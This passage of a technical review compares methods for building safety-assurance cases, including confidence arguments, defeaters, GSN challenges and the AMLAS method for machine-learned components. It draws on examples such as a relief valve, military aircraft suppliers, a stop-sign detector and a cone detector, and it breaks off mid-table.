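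  |   by less than 0.7 bar
  |
The valve opened at 7.3 bar or less in 20 tests      (measured)
  |
Evidence: results, gauge comparison, serial numbers
```

Logically, a side-claim is just another premise. If it and the measured claim are both true, the useful claim must also be true. The author has to state exactly what the tests leave out, so somebody can then measure it.

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the two steps with a problem from the Second World War. American bombers came back from missions with 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The counts covered only aircraft that returned, so the measured claim was about damage an aircraft could survive. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore recommended armour where there were no holes, although the counts had seemed to favour armouring the fuselage.

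An author records an open doubt as a defeater, which leaves the claim it affects and every claim above that one unsupported until somebody resolves it. The engineers may refute the defeater, change the valve or the argument, or accept a residual doubt after assessing its likelihood and consequences. For a claim C, they can use a cautious limit:

P(C is false) ≤ P(C is false | the reasoning is complete) + P(the reasoning is incomplete)

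If there is a 0.5% chance that the measurements are misleading and a 2% chance that deposits undermine the reasoning, the chance that the claim is false is at most 2.5%. Once evaluators accept the 2% as negligible, they leave it out when they judge whether the argument is sound. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it sounds odd to become confident that there are no faults by ignoring the doubts that might reveal some. Leaving doubts out is defensible only if the decision-maker sees the list of residual doubts along with the verdict.

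Bloomfield and Rushby keep the argument small by moving much of the material out of it. In a tutorial example by Michael Holloway, a father wants an assurance case before his son's friend Tim drives the boys to a game. Holloway's case itself explains why Tim's accident record and reputation matter. Bloomfield and Rushby would put that explanation in a separate "theory" of safe driving by young men, which specialists write and review once. The case would cite the theory and show that it applies to Tim.

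So Assurance 2.0 is a single argument only in a limited sense. Theories, the preparation of evidence and the details of hazard analysis are outside it. Its evaluators also record their assessment and their decision on deployment in a "sentencing statement", which Bloomfield and Rushby sometimes call the case about the case. To keep the main argument readable, Hawkins and colleagues separate reasons for belief from claims about the system, while Bloomfield and Rushby separate specialist knowledge from the argument that uses it. Separating out a theory lets experts check and reuse it, but an author may also cite a respectable theory that doesn't fit the system.

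#### Eliminated defeaters

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, keep a separate confidence case but change its contents in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*. They use Francis Bacon's idea that a hypothesis becomes more credible as people eliminate reasons to doubt it. They look for three kinds of doubt, called defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, an undermining defeater is a reason to think the evidence is wrong, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to think the claim could be false even if the evidence is right.

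```
All defeaters eliminated                                       3/4
  |
  +-- Rebutting: the valve opened above 8 bar when installed    1/1
  +-- Undermining: inaccurate gauge; wrong valve                2/2
  +-- Undercutting: deposits may make a used valve stick        0/1
```

(This assumes the installation records show no such opening.) The open doubt is easy to find, and there is no standard wording to read past. If engineers find that deposits do make the valve stick, Goodenough and colleagues would have them either fix the system or narrow the claim, for instance to a valve free of deposits.

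The score is much less useful. In Goodenough and colleagues' example, a program has four blocks of code, and one successful test runs three of them. The test eliminates three of the four doubts about errors in the blocks, and a proof eliminates the one doubt about the inference. The doubt about the untested block remains, as do three doubts about the test, including a wrong oracle and an outdated version, so the score is 4/8. They insist that the score is not a probability and that nobody should simplify it to 1/2, because the number of doubts matters.

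But that number depends on how the author words the argument. If the author argues over the two paths through the program instead of the four blocks, the same test eliminates one of two doubts about errors instead of three of four, though one doubt remains either way. An author could also split "inaccurate gauge" into "badly calibrated gauge" and "misread gauge", and raise the valve's score from 3/4 to 4/5 without learning anything. Goodenough and colleagues accept that scores for different arguments are not comparable, and that they do not yet account for some doubts being more likely or important than others. The list of doubts seems worth keeping without the score.

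#### Challenges on the diagram

Version 3 of the GSN standard lets a reviewer draw a doubt directly on the safety argument, in what the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group calls the dialectic extension. A dashed arrow runs from the challenge to its target, and a cross marks anything that the challenge defeats:

```
The relief valve opens below 8 bar
      |
      X <- - - - Deposits may make a used valve stick
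      |
Laboratory report
```

The arrow points to the link because nobody disputes the report. The working group warns that people easily challenge valid evidence when their real objection is to how the argument uses it. A challenge may be a claim, which needs its own argument, or counter-evidence. Somebody can then challenge the challenge, for example with inspection records that show no deposits. If the second challenge succeeds, the cross moves from the link to the first challenge.

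The notation shows clearly where people disagree, but not how much the disagreement matters. When a cross appears, experts have to judge how much it weakens the rest of the argument. A claim with other good evidence may still hold in a weaker form, but the claim about the valve has only this report to support it. A cross on the link in a finished diagram may mean that the author has accepted a residual doubt, but the accompanying text has to give the reason for accepting it. The working group recommends running a systematic process to completion with expert judgement, which gives little guidance on when to stop.

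The term "undercutting" can also confuse people who combine these methods. In the 2012 framework by Goodenough and colleagues, it means attacking an inference, while in the GSN guidance it means challenging any part of an argument with evidence. Counter-evidence that attacks a claim directly is therefore undercutting in GSN but rebutting in the 2012 framework.

### True, false or uncertain

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, build on Assurance 2.0 but avoid numbers. An assessor marks a claim true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong. Strong knowledge requires evidence that points consistently one way, an uncontroversial interpretation, a trusted source and a sound method. Otherwise the claim is uncertain, unless somebody can reliably control whether it holds. The author may then treat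 it as an assumption. The operator's inspections might justify this for the valve if they were frequent enough.

Under their rule for side-claims, the main claim takes the value of the claims below it if the side-claim is true, and is uncertain otherwise. This makes sense for the deposits, because if the opening pressure rises by an unknown amount, tests of a new valve cannot settle the question.

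The rule can give the wrong result when the claim below is false. Suppose one test reached 7.4 bar. "The valve opened at 7.3 bar or less" is then false, and the rule makes "the valve opens below 8 bar" false as well, even if the side-claim is true. But the valve may well open below 8 bar. Bloomfield and Rushby avoid this mistake by marking the upper claim unsupported, since losing a reason to believe something does not refute it. Hafver and colleagues' rule is safe only where the side-claim shows that the two claims are either both true or both false.

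Under Hafver and colleagues' scheme, one uncertain claim makes the top claim uncertain. If a case rests on 100 claims and each has an independent 99% chance of meeting the standard for strong knowledge, the chance that all of them do is only 37%. The researchers accept this because they think nobody should accept an argument with remaining uncertainties. That is much stricter than accepting justified deficits, and a decision-maker might see "uncertain" so often that it stops being informative. They demonstrate the method on a simple example, a machine-learning tool for finding cracks, and have not yet tested it on real cases.

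### What each design offers its users

| Design | Author | Reviewer | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate confidence argument | Gets prompts for questions that are easy to forget, but writes nine claims for one report | Can follow the hazards quickly, but has to consult a second structure for the doubts | Gets a short account of the risks, which may omit the deposits |
| Assurance 2.0 | Writes fewer claims, but has to state every condition precisely and find suitable theories | Sees each condition next to the step that needs it, but depends on specialists to check the theories | Gets a list of residual doubts and a written verdict, but may read "sound" as "free of doubt" |
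| Eliminated defeaters | Knows what kinds of doubt to look for, but can inflate the score | Sees at once which doubts are open, but cannot compare scores | Gets a simple figure that looks like a probability and isn't one |
| Challenges on the diagram | Can add doubts to an existing argument, but has to decide how far each defeat spreads | Can object at the exact point of disagreement, but the diagram soon becomes crowded | Sees that people questioned the case, but not how serious the remaining doubts are |

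The side-claim seems the best way to deal with valve deposits, because the doubt is about the tank's safety and 0.7 bar gives the engineers something definite to measure. The gauge and the serial numbers need only a line each in the evidence package, and nine claims would be excessive.

A separate confidence argument is worthwhile when the reasons for trusting evidence are long or disputed. If two laboratories disagreed about how to test such valves, the explanation might take several pages, and putting it in the safety argument would make the claim about the valve hard to find. An author can use both forms in one case, with a side-claim for the deposits and an ACP for the dispute between the laboratories. The decision-maker would still need a single list of the doubts remaining in both.

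## Trials and industrial use of the separation

Hawkins and colleagues base their 2011 claim of clearer and smaller safety arguments on preliminary experience, but they do not name the projects, count the elements before and after the separation, or explain who judged the clarity. Their only worked example is the hypothetical insulin pump.

Separating the arguments was bound to make the safety argument smaller. Moving 40 of its 100 elements into a confidence argument shrinks it by 40%, even if the confidence argument then needs another 60 elements to be complete. Greater clarity would be a more interesting result, but only readers who had not written the argument could confirm it.

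### Two York case studies

The nearest thing to a trial is *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* (Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues, 2011), which applied the software argument patterns from the 2009 interim defence standard to two real products. The patterns cover each stage of a design, from the whole software system down to the code. At every stage, the author of the safety argument has to argue again that the safety requirements are valid, traceable and satisfied, that the designers have introduced no hazardous errors, and that somebody has worked out what could still go wrong.

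#### A driverless off-road vehicle

The first product was the Wildcat, an all-terrain vehicle that BAE Systems had adapted to follow a GPS route without a driver and avoid static objects. When the Wildcat loses the GPS signal, it estimates its position using inertial sensors. The error in this estimate can keep growing, for instance in a long tunnel, until the vehicle hits something it had planned to avoid. The researchers who wrote the argument had never used the patterns and had little experience of safety cases. Their argument covered only one hazard, a collision after the loss of the signal.

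The patterns require the author to start from what the software might do to cause the hazard, which the Wildcat's requirements did not state. Under one requirement, if the vehicle lost the signal, it should keep to its last good path until the signal returned. Hardware, software or both could do this. The researchers rewrote the requirement as a failure of the software to plan a safe path when the signal is lost or blocked. They could then set requirements for the software itself, such as stopping the vehicle if the signal is missing for more than 30 seconds.

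This correction was useful, but it came from tracing the causes of a hazard and would not have needed a second argument. The researchers hardly used the confidence argument, because they stopped at the point where an author would normally cite evidence. At 20 kilometres an hour, for example, the Wildcat would cover nearly 170 metres in 30 seconds, so the limit is safe only if the position estimate stays accurate over that distance. A test could support this claim, and a confidence argument could then address whether the test was fair. A test on dry ground might not be, since the researchers note that the inertial data become unreliable when the vehicle skids. They had no test results to cite, so they could not make an argument of this kind.

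#### An avionics unit

The second product was a safety-critical avionics unit, which the researchers do not identify further. Its software consists of a controller, which carries out the unit's functions, and a safety monitor, which receives the same inputs and blocks any critical output that would break one of the system's safety properties. The engineers had defined these properties in Z, a mathematical specification language. Development was at an early stage, so parts of the argument relied on plans for later work.

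Here the patterns revealed several assurance deficits, mainly a gap between the safety properties and the evidence. The system tests checked the software against the properties, but tests of smaller parts checked each part against its own specification, and static analysis checked the code against annotations written into it. For example, a safety property might require the monitor to veto an output whenever a sensor reads above 50, while the specification for one part gives the limit as 500. That part would let the output through at a reading of 400 and pass its test. If the annotation repeated the mistake, the static analysis would succeed too. The system tests would catch the error only if they included a reading between 50 and 500.

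The researchers concluded that the best remedy was to restate the safety properties explicitly at each level of the design. They also found that the engineers had looked only at the architecture level for new ways the software could fail, and not very systematically.

Hawkins and colleagues say the team might otherwise have found these gaps later, at greater cost. This is plausible, but nobody built an argument for the same unit without the patterns, and a good reviewer might have asked the same questions. The researchers were assessing their own catalogue and give no figures for deficits found, hours spent or money saved.

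The avionics developers noticed that many of the things they concentrated on were general assurance activities, which did not address any specific way the software could contribute to a hazard. This is close to the distinction between confidence and safety, and engineers on a real project found it informative. However, the patterns are only "broadly in line" with the two-layer structure, and neither case study tested a separate confidence argument attached at assurance claim points (ACPs).

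### Defence suppliers and military aircraft

A company that buys software from many suppliers has a different use for the separation: it can keep the subject of their arguments fixed while varying how much confidence they must provide. Hawkins and Kelly designed their 2012 framework to do this for a complex defence project. They report that on earlier projects of this type, the company assembling the finished platform often had to do a great deal of expensive extra work because suppliers had inconsistent ideas of what was acceptable, provided too little evidence, or did not understand how their software could contribute to a hazard on the platform.

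Under the framework, each supplier first learns which hazards its software might contribute to and how critical each contribution is. Its risk argument must then address the same five principles whatever the criticality. One of them is that the software satisfies its safety requirements, and this table gives the confidence needed for it:

| Criticality | What the supplier has to show |
|---|---|
| Critical | The software will always meet the requirement, with no uncertainty |
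| High | The supplier has taken all reasonably practicable steps, and any remaining uncertainty is unlikely to lead to a violation |
| Medium | The remaining uncertainty would lead to a violation only in exceptional, defined circumstances |
| Low | The remaining uncertainty could lead to a violation, but not one that anybody would expect in normal operation |

This is a sensible way to divide the work. Even a supplier of low-criticality software has to explain how its product could contribute to an accident, and saves effort only on the evidence. A supplier that has followed a civil standard such as DO-178B can reuse that work, but must show how it addresses each principle and fill any gaps.

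The top row of the table requires what Hawkins and Kelly call "absolute assurance", which nobody can deliver. A year earlier, they had both endorsed the statement that eliminating every assurance deficit is not normally achievable. A supplier who takes the row literally has to make a false promise or decline the contract. Customers and suppliers would presumably settle for something like the second row, and the difference between critical and high would then depend on negotiation. Hawkins and Kelly, who designed the framework, believe it strikes the right balance between guidance and freedom, but it would take completed contracts to confirm this.

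Reinhardt addressed missing evidence from the customer's side in his 2013 thesis on aircraft for the Australian Defence Force. His examples include a flight control system and a flight management system. His framework covers how well an aircraft's architecture prevents or tolerates faults, how much people know about the behaviours it relies on, and how good the evidence for that knowledge is. When any of these falls short, an assessor decides whether the limitation is tolerable. If it is not, the developer generates more evidence, and the assessor works out the risk of any intolerable limitation that remains.

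Reinhardt's framework closely resembles the treatment of assurance deficits, although it divides the subject by architecture, behaviour and evidence rather than by safety and confidence. He adds a method for writing the framework into contracts. This matters because a contract determines what the supplier has to hand over. For example, if a fixed-price contract doesn't mention an analysis of the flight control software and an assessor asks for it a month before delivery, the customer has to pay extra, wait, or fly the aircraft without it.

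Reinhardt's evaluation was broader than the one at York. He asked his peers for their opinions in a workshop and a questionnaire, compared the framework with real aircraft architectures and the records of past projects, and used it on several projects to help conduct audits and evaluate contracts. But he could not apply the whole framework to an actual project, and writes that this would be needed for more definitive evidence of its benefits and limits.

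He also identifies incentives as a major factor in whether safety standards work. If he is right, better-organised arguments will achieve little where people lose money or time by reporting the deficits they know about. An ACP gives an engineer a place to record that an analysis is missing, but the engineer's manager may still prefer that it go unrecorded.

### Road vehicles

The car industry has adopted parts of the method. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association's 2019 guidelines on automotive safety arguments use ACPs, and that in 2014 Birch and colleagues adapted the split between risk and confidence into a layered model for cars. The paper's own proposal, for automated vehicles, comes from researchers at the Technical University of Braunschweig, the truck maker MAN and the testing company TÜV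 SÜD. It draws on a model developed in a German project on automated trucks that travel between logistics centres.

#### Conformance and compliance

The proposal requires separate arguments about risk, confidence, conformance (following a standard voluntarily) and compliance (obeying a law or regulation). The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group had treated the last two as conformance.

If a truck maker chooses to follow ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, its claim to have done so belongs in the conformance argument. If a regulator later makes the standard compulsory, the same claim, with the same evidence, becomes a matter of compliance. Loba and colleagues acknowledge that this can make conformance and compliance hard to separate. A practical solution would be to keep the detailed argument in one place and refer to it from the other, so that it only has to be updated once.

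The distinction still seems worth making because the two arguments require different work. To argue for conformance, the author has to justify the choice of standards, and new standards for automated driving appear often and sometimes compete. There is no such choice with laws, but someone has to translate them into engineering requirements, which is difficult when the wording is open to interpretation and few court rulings show how to read it for automated vehicles.

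#### Company processes in the risk argument

The boundary between risk and confidence is a less obvious difficulty. Loba and colleagues repeat the rule that everything in a risk argument must have a direct role in the causal chain to a hazard. But they also divide the risk argument into a product argument about the vehicle and a process argument about its manufacturer's safety policies, training and safety culture.

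Most of these claims belong in the confidence argument. If the engineers skipped a training course but designed the same truck, the truck would be no more dangerous. But the process argument also covers maintenance, and neglected brakes do make a truck more dangerous. A strict author would therefore split the process argument, leaving the condition of the brakes in the risk argument and moving the designers' training to the confidence argument.

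Loba and colleagues may have good reasons not to do this. Assessors of automated vehicles often want to know whether a company is trustworthy, and other published frameworks include safety culture near the top of the argument. But once the risk argument includes general claims about the company, it is hard to keep out the kind of material that Hawkins and colleagues originally wanted to remove.

#### Explaining the argument to outsiders

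The proposal adds two arguments. A contextualization argument explains the vehicle, its operating conditions and the company's vocabulary to outsiders. A soundness argument covers the methods used to deal with uncertainty in the case, such as independent reviews and defeaters, and may contain the overall confidence argument. It should explain why the author attached ACPs to some elements, an explanation the GSN guidance does not call for, and how the ACPs together provide enough confidence.

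The original division into two arguments has grown to seven: product, process, confidence, conformance, compliance, contextualization and soundness. A large truck maker can probably assign a specialist to each, but somebody still has to notice when two arguments conflict. For example, the product argument might rely on a remote operator responding within 10 seconds, while the service described in the contextualization argument has a promised response time of 30 seconds.

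Loba and colleagues write that practical experience has shown that distinguishing conformance from compliance makes communication with stakeholders clearer. They do not say how many safety cases this experience covers or how anyone judged the clarity. They intend to publish more of the underlying model, which should make it easier to check whether real claims fit it.

### Worked examples

Several other extensions of the method are supported by examples that their inventors chose. One example in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* is the emergency chute on an airliner's door. The chute should deploy when somebody opens the door in an emergency, but not when the crew open it after an ordinary flight. The design depends on routine maintenance, so an operational claim point leads to an argument that an independent inspector checks the work and that somebody reviews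 the maintenance log before the aircraft flies. A second claim point covers the crew's procedure for switching the doors to manual.

The example shows clearly that the design depends on maintenance, but not that maintenance staff would read or use the argument. The paper cites research by Hayes, who found that operational managers rarely think about specific situations in terms of risk. Acfield and Weaver went further and concluded that a safety case is not the right approach to operational decisions. The paper responds that operators need a simpler argument with clear links to the design. An airline could test this by giving some of its maintenance planners the new argument and others the existing documents, then asking both groups what would happen if they postponed a particular check.

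The common characteristics map from *A Systematic Approach to Justifying Sufficient Confidence in Software Safety Arguments* and the scoring method of Ayoub and colleagues are also supported by illustrative examples. Such examples can show that a method is workable, but other people would need to use it to find out whether two engineers would independently identify the same weaknesses or give similar scores.

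### What practitioners do instead

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems. On average they had 16 years' experience in assurance. Cars were the most common field, followed by defence, and several people had worked in more than one industry. Two analysts independently labelled the transcripts, then met to discuss their disagreements. This table lists some of the methods that the practitioners had used to assess or increase confidence:

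| Method | Practitioners, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Review by colleagues or independent reviewers | 19 |
| Defeaters | 12 |
| Checklists | 9 |
| Examining each step of the argument in turn | 5 |
| Considering the qualities of the people who worked on the case | 5 |
| Separate confidence arguments | 3 |
| Assurance 2.0 | 2 or fewer |

Fifteen of the 19 had used GSN or something like it, so at least 12 people knew a suitable notation but had not reported writing a separate confidence argument. The method is in use, but it was far from standard practice in this group.

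Even if the 19 interviewees were a random sample of all practitioners, a count of three would be consistent with anything from about 3% to 40% of practitioners using the method. But Diemert and colleagues recruited them through their own professional networks. The interviewers also asked an open question about methods rather than reading out a list, so some interviewees may have forgotten to mention a confidence argument they once wrote.

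#### Why so few

Thirteen practitioners named extra work as an obstacle to assessing confidence, and 12 named inadequate guidance. These answers concerned confidence assessment in general, and some complaints were mainly about numerical methods, so the answers do not show why people avoid separate confidence arguments.

Extra work is still a likely reason. Diemert and colleagues mention an industrial case with around 500 elements, for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. If an author put ACPs on 50 elements or links in such a case and followed the 2011 patterns in full, the standard wording alone would produce 200 to 450 claims, or four to nine for each ACP. One practitioner said that even asking people to look at every step of a GSN argument becomes labour-intensive.

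ACPs may also be little used because they have had little time to spread. Diemert and colleagues cite a 2012 survey of 52 practitioners by Nair and colleagues, who found that people rarely used graphical and structured notations for safety cases. In the 2024 study, 17 of 19 participants had used a structured notation. The two groups are not strictly comparable, but GSN dates from the early 1990s and seems to have taken decades to become common. ACPs entered the GSN standard only in 2021, so low use by 2024 is weak evidence that engineers tried them and found them unhelpful.

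A third possibility is that practitioners already get much of the benefit from other methods. One practitioner said that when their company applied defeaters to the safety cases it had been producing for each release of a product, the team found about 25 problems it had not seen before, roughly 12 of which were not easy to fix. This is one person's recollection, and taking a fresh look at familiar documents, rather than the method itself, may explain some of the findings. But neither York case study offers a concrete result of this kind.

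Practitioners also complained that they did not know when to stop looking for defeaters, and some worried that leaving resolved defeaters in the finished case would invite undue criticism from readers who did not know the technique. A separate confidence argument might help with the second problem, because the author can record resolved doubts there without cluttering the claims about hazards.

The practitioners valued assessing confidence. Seventeen said that it had benefited their projects, though three had also known it to harm particular projects. Eight thought it should be mandatory and eight that it should be recommended. Many of those who didn't choose "mandatory" knew of no widely recognised method except review, and gave this as their reason. Only six had used the results to help decide whether to deploy a system, while 14 had used them to communicate with other people. This matters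 when choosing a format, because a confidence argument that persuades a fellow engineer may be of little use to a manager who has to decide quickly on a release.

### What a fair comparison would require

None of these projects compared a single argument with a two-layer version of it. The York researchers had no team working without the patterns, Reinhardt tested a different framework, and Loba and colleagues reported their experience. Diemert and colleagues call for controlled experiments on methods of assessing confidence, along with large case studies that record how much effort each method takes.

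An experiment on the separation would have to keep the content constant. Under the 2011 method, authors ask about trustworthiness, appropriateness and deficits, and put the answers in a second argument. If reviewers did better with a two-layer case, the improvement might come entirely from answering the questions. The experimenter would therefore need three versions of one safety case: an ordinary single argument, a single argument that also answers the questions, and a two-layer argument with the same answers. Comparing the last two would isolate the effect of the separation.

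The experimenter could plant flaws in all three, such as an unanalysed interaction between two hazards or a test report for the wrong version of the software, and count how many the reviewers find. Some flaws should involve both layers. For example, a deficit in the confidence argument might depend on an alarm that the safety argument describes as optional. Separation could make such flaws harder to spot, so an experiment without them would favour the two-layer version.

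The trial need not be large. Suppose reviewers find 50% of the flaws in one version and 70% in another. An 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 93 attempts to find a flaw in each version. If each reviewer looks for ten planted flaws, that is about ten reviewers per version, or 30 in all, and somewhat more in practice because some reviewers are better than others at finding flaws of every kind. The hardest part would probably be finding 30 or 40 practitioners who could spare a day or two to review a long safety case, since Diemert and colleagues had to invite 29 to obtain 19 interviews.

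## Confidence arguments and deficits for machine-learned components

A reviewer who knows when thrust reversers should deploy can find a flaw in conventional software by reading the code and spotting an "or" where there should be an "and". A machine-learned component, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images, has no equivalent line of code to check. Its developers feed labelled examples to a training program, which adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network's outputs mostly match the labels. The reviewer therefore has to rely much more on the confidence argument, which gives reasons for trusting the examples and the tests.

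The training examples also serve as part of the specification. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, note that people often treat the requirements as implicit in the data, which is convenient but risky for rare events such as accidents. They mention a model for detecting acute kidney failure for which 93.6% of the training data came from male patients. Such data can amount to a requirement that the model work mainly for men, which nobody would write explicitly.

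The labels serve as the test oracle, and they can be wrong too. The guidance cites an eye disease study in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote.

Test results are also harder to carry over from one situation to another. A network that works on clear days may fail in low sun, and developers can rarely tell from the failure what to change. They usually collect more images with low sun and retrain. Retraining produces a different network, so the earlier test results no longer apply to the product.

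### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for building the safety case of a single learned component, mainly one trained in advance on labelled data. At the end of each of its six stages, whoever is writing the safety case fills in a GSN pattern. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car.

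| Stage | What the developers do for the detector | Where the argument goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Take requirements from the car's safety analysis, such as detecting a sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames | Main argument, which assumes that the car's safety analysis is right |
| 2. Requirements | Translate these into targets they can measure on a model, over stated ranges of rain, fog and light | Main argument, with a written justification |
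| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the images | Confidence argument |
| 4. Learning | Choose, train and test candidate models | Confidence argument |
| 5. Verification | Test the chosen model on images its developers have not seen, and prove some properties mathematically where possible | Main argument |
| 6. Deployment | Check that the model still works on the car's computer, and monitor it in use | Main argument |

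The two confidence arguments attach to one claim from stage 2, that the model satisfies its safety requirements. The claim has the data and the model as context, with an ACP for each:

```
Data ----■---- The model satisfies its ----■---- Model
         |     safety requirements         |
         |               |                 |
   Data argument    Verification    Learning argument
     (stage 3)       (stage 5)          (stage 4)
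```

#### The data argument

The data argument must justify the claims that the data requirements are good enough to produce a safe model and that the data meet them. The images must be relevant, meaning that they resemble what the car's own camera will record on the roads where it will drive. They must also be complete (covering the conditions the car will meet), accurate (correctly labelled) and balanced (with no important type of sign too scarce). Accuracy mostly concerns trustworthiness, and the other three mostly concern appropriateness.

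Completeness is the hardest to achieve. Paterson and colleagues list six features that might affect the detector, including rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign, each with three or four levels, which gives 1,728 combinations for one type of sign. They ask for images of every viable combination, and in their example the developers find too few with heavy rain and add synthetic ones. Someone then has to show that synthetic rain affects the detector as real rain does.

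Unlike the 2011 patterns, the data pattern contains no claim that somebody has looked for the remaining deficits. Instead, developers must justify any discrepancy between the data and the data requirements, which exposes a gap only if somebody thought to write a requirement covering it. If nobody had listed glare, a set of images without glare would have met every requirement.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) had a better safeguard against this in the templates they wrote for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. As in Assurance 2.0, they record doubts in the main argument as defeaters. They also held two workshops where outside experts suggested defeaters, and an outsider who had driven into a low sun might well have suggested glare.

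#### Two tests of the same model

AMLAS places two similar tests in different arguments. The developers' own test goes in the learning argument, which is attached at an ACP, and the verification test goes in the main argument. The rule about subject matter does not explain this difference, because both tests provide evidence about the detector.

AMLAS requires developers to have no access to the verification images because a model chosen for its high test score tends to do worse on new images. Suppose the developers train 20 candidate models, each of which really finds 90% of signs, and test them on 500 signs. If the candidates' errors are independent, the best will score about 92.5% by luck, and the developers will pick that one. On new images, it would score about 90%.

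The main argument also contains claims that the verification was independent and that the test platform resembled the real one. These claims are about the testing, so the 2011 rule would put them in the confidence argument. AMLAS uses ACPs for the data and the training, which have the most supporting material, but does not otherwise strictly separate the layers. Paterson and colleagues add that the documents cited at stage 1, such as the description of the car's environment, may also need confidence arguments. They leave these arguments out of the diagram to keep it clear, so an author who copies it could easily forget them.

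#### The translation into a metric

The doubts at stage 2 may be the most serious, but they have only a justification and no ACP. In the example, the developers replace three safety requirements with a single target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are real signs, and how well its boxes fit them.

Suppose a detector finds 90% of the signs with no false alarms, but misses the other 10% however the developers adjust it. Its average precision is 0.90, which meets the target, but the original requirement allowed it to miss only 5% of the signs. The figures are illustrative, and Paterson and colleagues do want the author to show that a model meeting the target also meets all three requirements, a check that would expose this detector's failure. The 2021 guidance also warns against relying too heavily on one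 measure.

#### Use so far

Researchers have applied AMLAS to a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a satellite that detects wildfires, and a car's emergency braking system. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), the braking study, reports that AMLAS produces 34 evidence artefacts, which is a lot of documentation for one component. According to Paterson and colleagues, AMLAS has also supported ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 international specification on the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, whose scope includes the verification and validation of learned components.

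These applications show that people other than the inventors can use the method. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating how well it works. They list some basic open questions, including how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify the four data headings from a safety perspective.

### The system around the model

AMLAS starts from requirements that others have worked out. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) makes it one module of a larger structure. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The top level is an ethical argument about who benefits from the system and who bears the risk. The level below is a safety argument for the whole system, supported by arguments about the models inside it. AMLAS supplies the pattern for models with a specific purpose, and a separate module covers general-purpose ones.

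The system argument also has ACPs. One is on the link to the list of hazardous scenarios and leads to an argument about how people generated, reviewed and updated that list. This system-level argument supports the assumption made at stage 1 of AMLAS.

The sepsis system recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Sudden changes of dose can seriously harm a patient, so the researchers compared the model's recommendations with what clinicians had done in the same 2,160 cases. The clinicians had made large changes in 3% of the cases, while the model recommended them in 35%. The researchers then retrained the model with a penalty for large changes, which reduced its figure to 8%.

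A general measure of how well the model treated patients might never have revealed the problem. Somebody had to know that abrupt changes are dangerous and count them. A deficit remains after retraining, because the model still recommends 170 large changes where clinicians made 60, and whoever writes the safety case has to find out whether the extra ones would have harmed anybody.

### One performance figure and its deficits

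*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) follows one figure from testing into operation. Its example is a driving function that recognises highway construction sites, partly by detecting traffic cones. In testing, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. This recall of 95.66% is the evidence for a claim about the model's performance.

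If the misses are independent, sampling error is only about 0.8 percentage points either way. That is a small doubt beside the others. Herd and colleagues add uncertainty to the claim because people may know too little about the quality of the dataset, but they do not itemise what is unknown. AMLAS offers a way to do so. The deficits in this table are possibilities, and Herd and colleagues do not report finding them:

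| AMLAS topic | Possible deficit behind the 95.66% | Could data from driving reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Nobody has compared the test cones with those on the roads where the vehicle will drive | Yes, if somebody labels a sample of the new images |
| Completeness | Few of the 2,440 cones may have been in rain or darkness | Yes, but only driving in rain or darkness |
| Accuracy | The labellers may have overlooked cones, and one that the detector also missed would not count as a miss | No, somebody has to check the labels |
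| Balance | Most of the cones may come from a few crowded scenes, so the average may not apply to a lone cone | Yes, from sites with few cones |
| Independence | The developers may have seen the test images when they chose the model | Yes, because they cannot have seen the new ones |
| Deployment | Engineers may have compressed the model after the test to fit the vehicle's computer | Yes, but repeating the test on that computer is quicker |

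The accuracy row is easy to overlook. If the labellers missed 100 cones and the detector missed them too, the true recall would be 2,334 out of 2,540, or about 92%.

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) cites a paper by Simon Burton, Habli, Hawkins and others on confidence arguments for evidence of machine-learning performance in automated driving. Paterson and colleagues credit Burton and colleagues with an argument structure for learned functions that addresses how uncertainty affects confidence in the argument. In 2024, Herd and Burton used subjective logic to work out how much machine-learning metrics contribute to safety, and the cone example extends that work.

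### How a deficit shrinks or grows in operation

Subjective logic splits an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. For r favourable and s unfavourable observations, Herd and colleagues use:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

For the cone test, these come to 0.9558, 0.0434 and 0.0008. The uncertainty is tiny because the formula bases it only on the number of cones. To account for a deficit in the dataset, the engineers have to add uncertainty and decide how much. If they set it to 0.20 and reduce the other two values in proportion, the result is what the formula would give for only eight cones instead of 2,440.

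Once the vehicle is in use, a monitor examines the video in windows of ten frames. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones in range. Frames without a violation are favourable observations, and the method adds them to the earlier evidence. Violations carry an additional penalty, which moves belief directly into disbelief. If the share of belief that moves equals the disbelief from that window, the claim might develop like this (figures rounded):

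| Point in time | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
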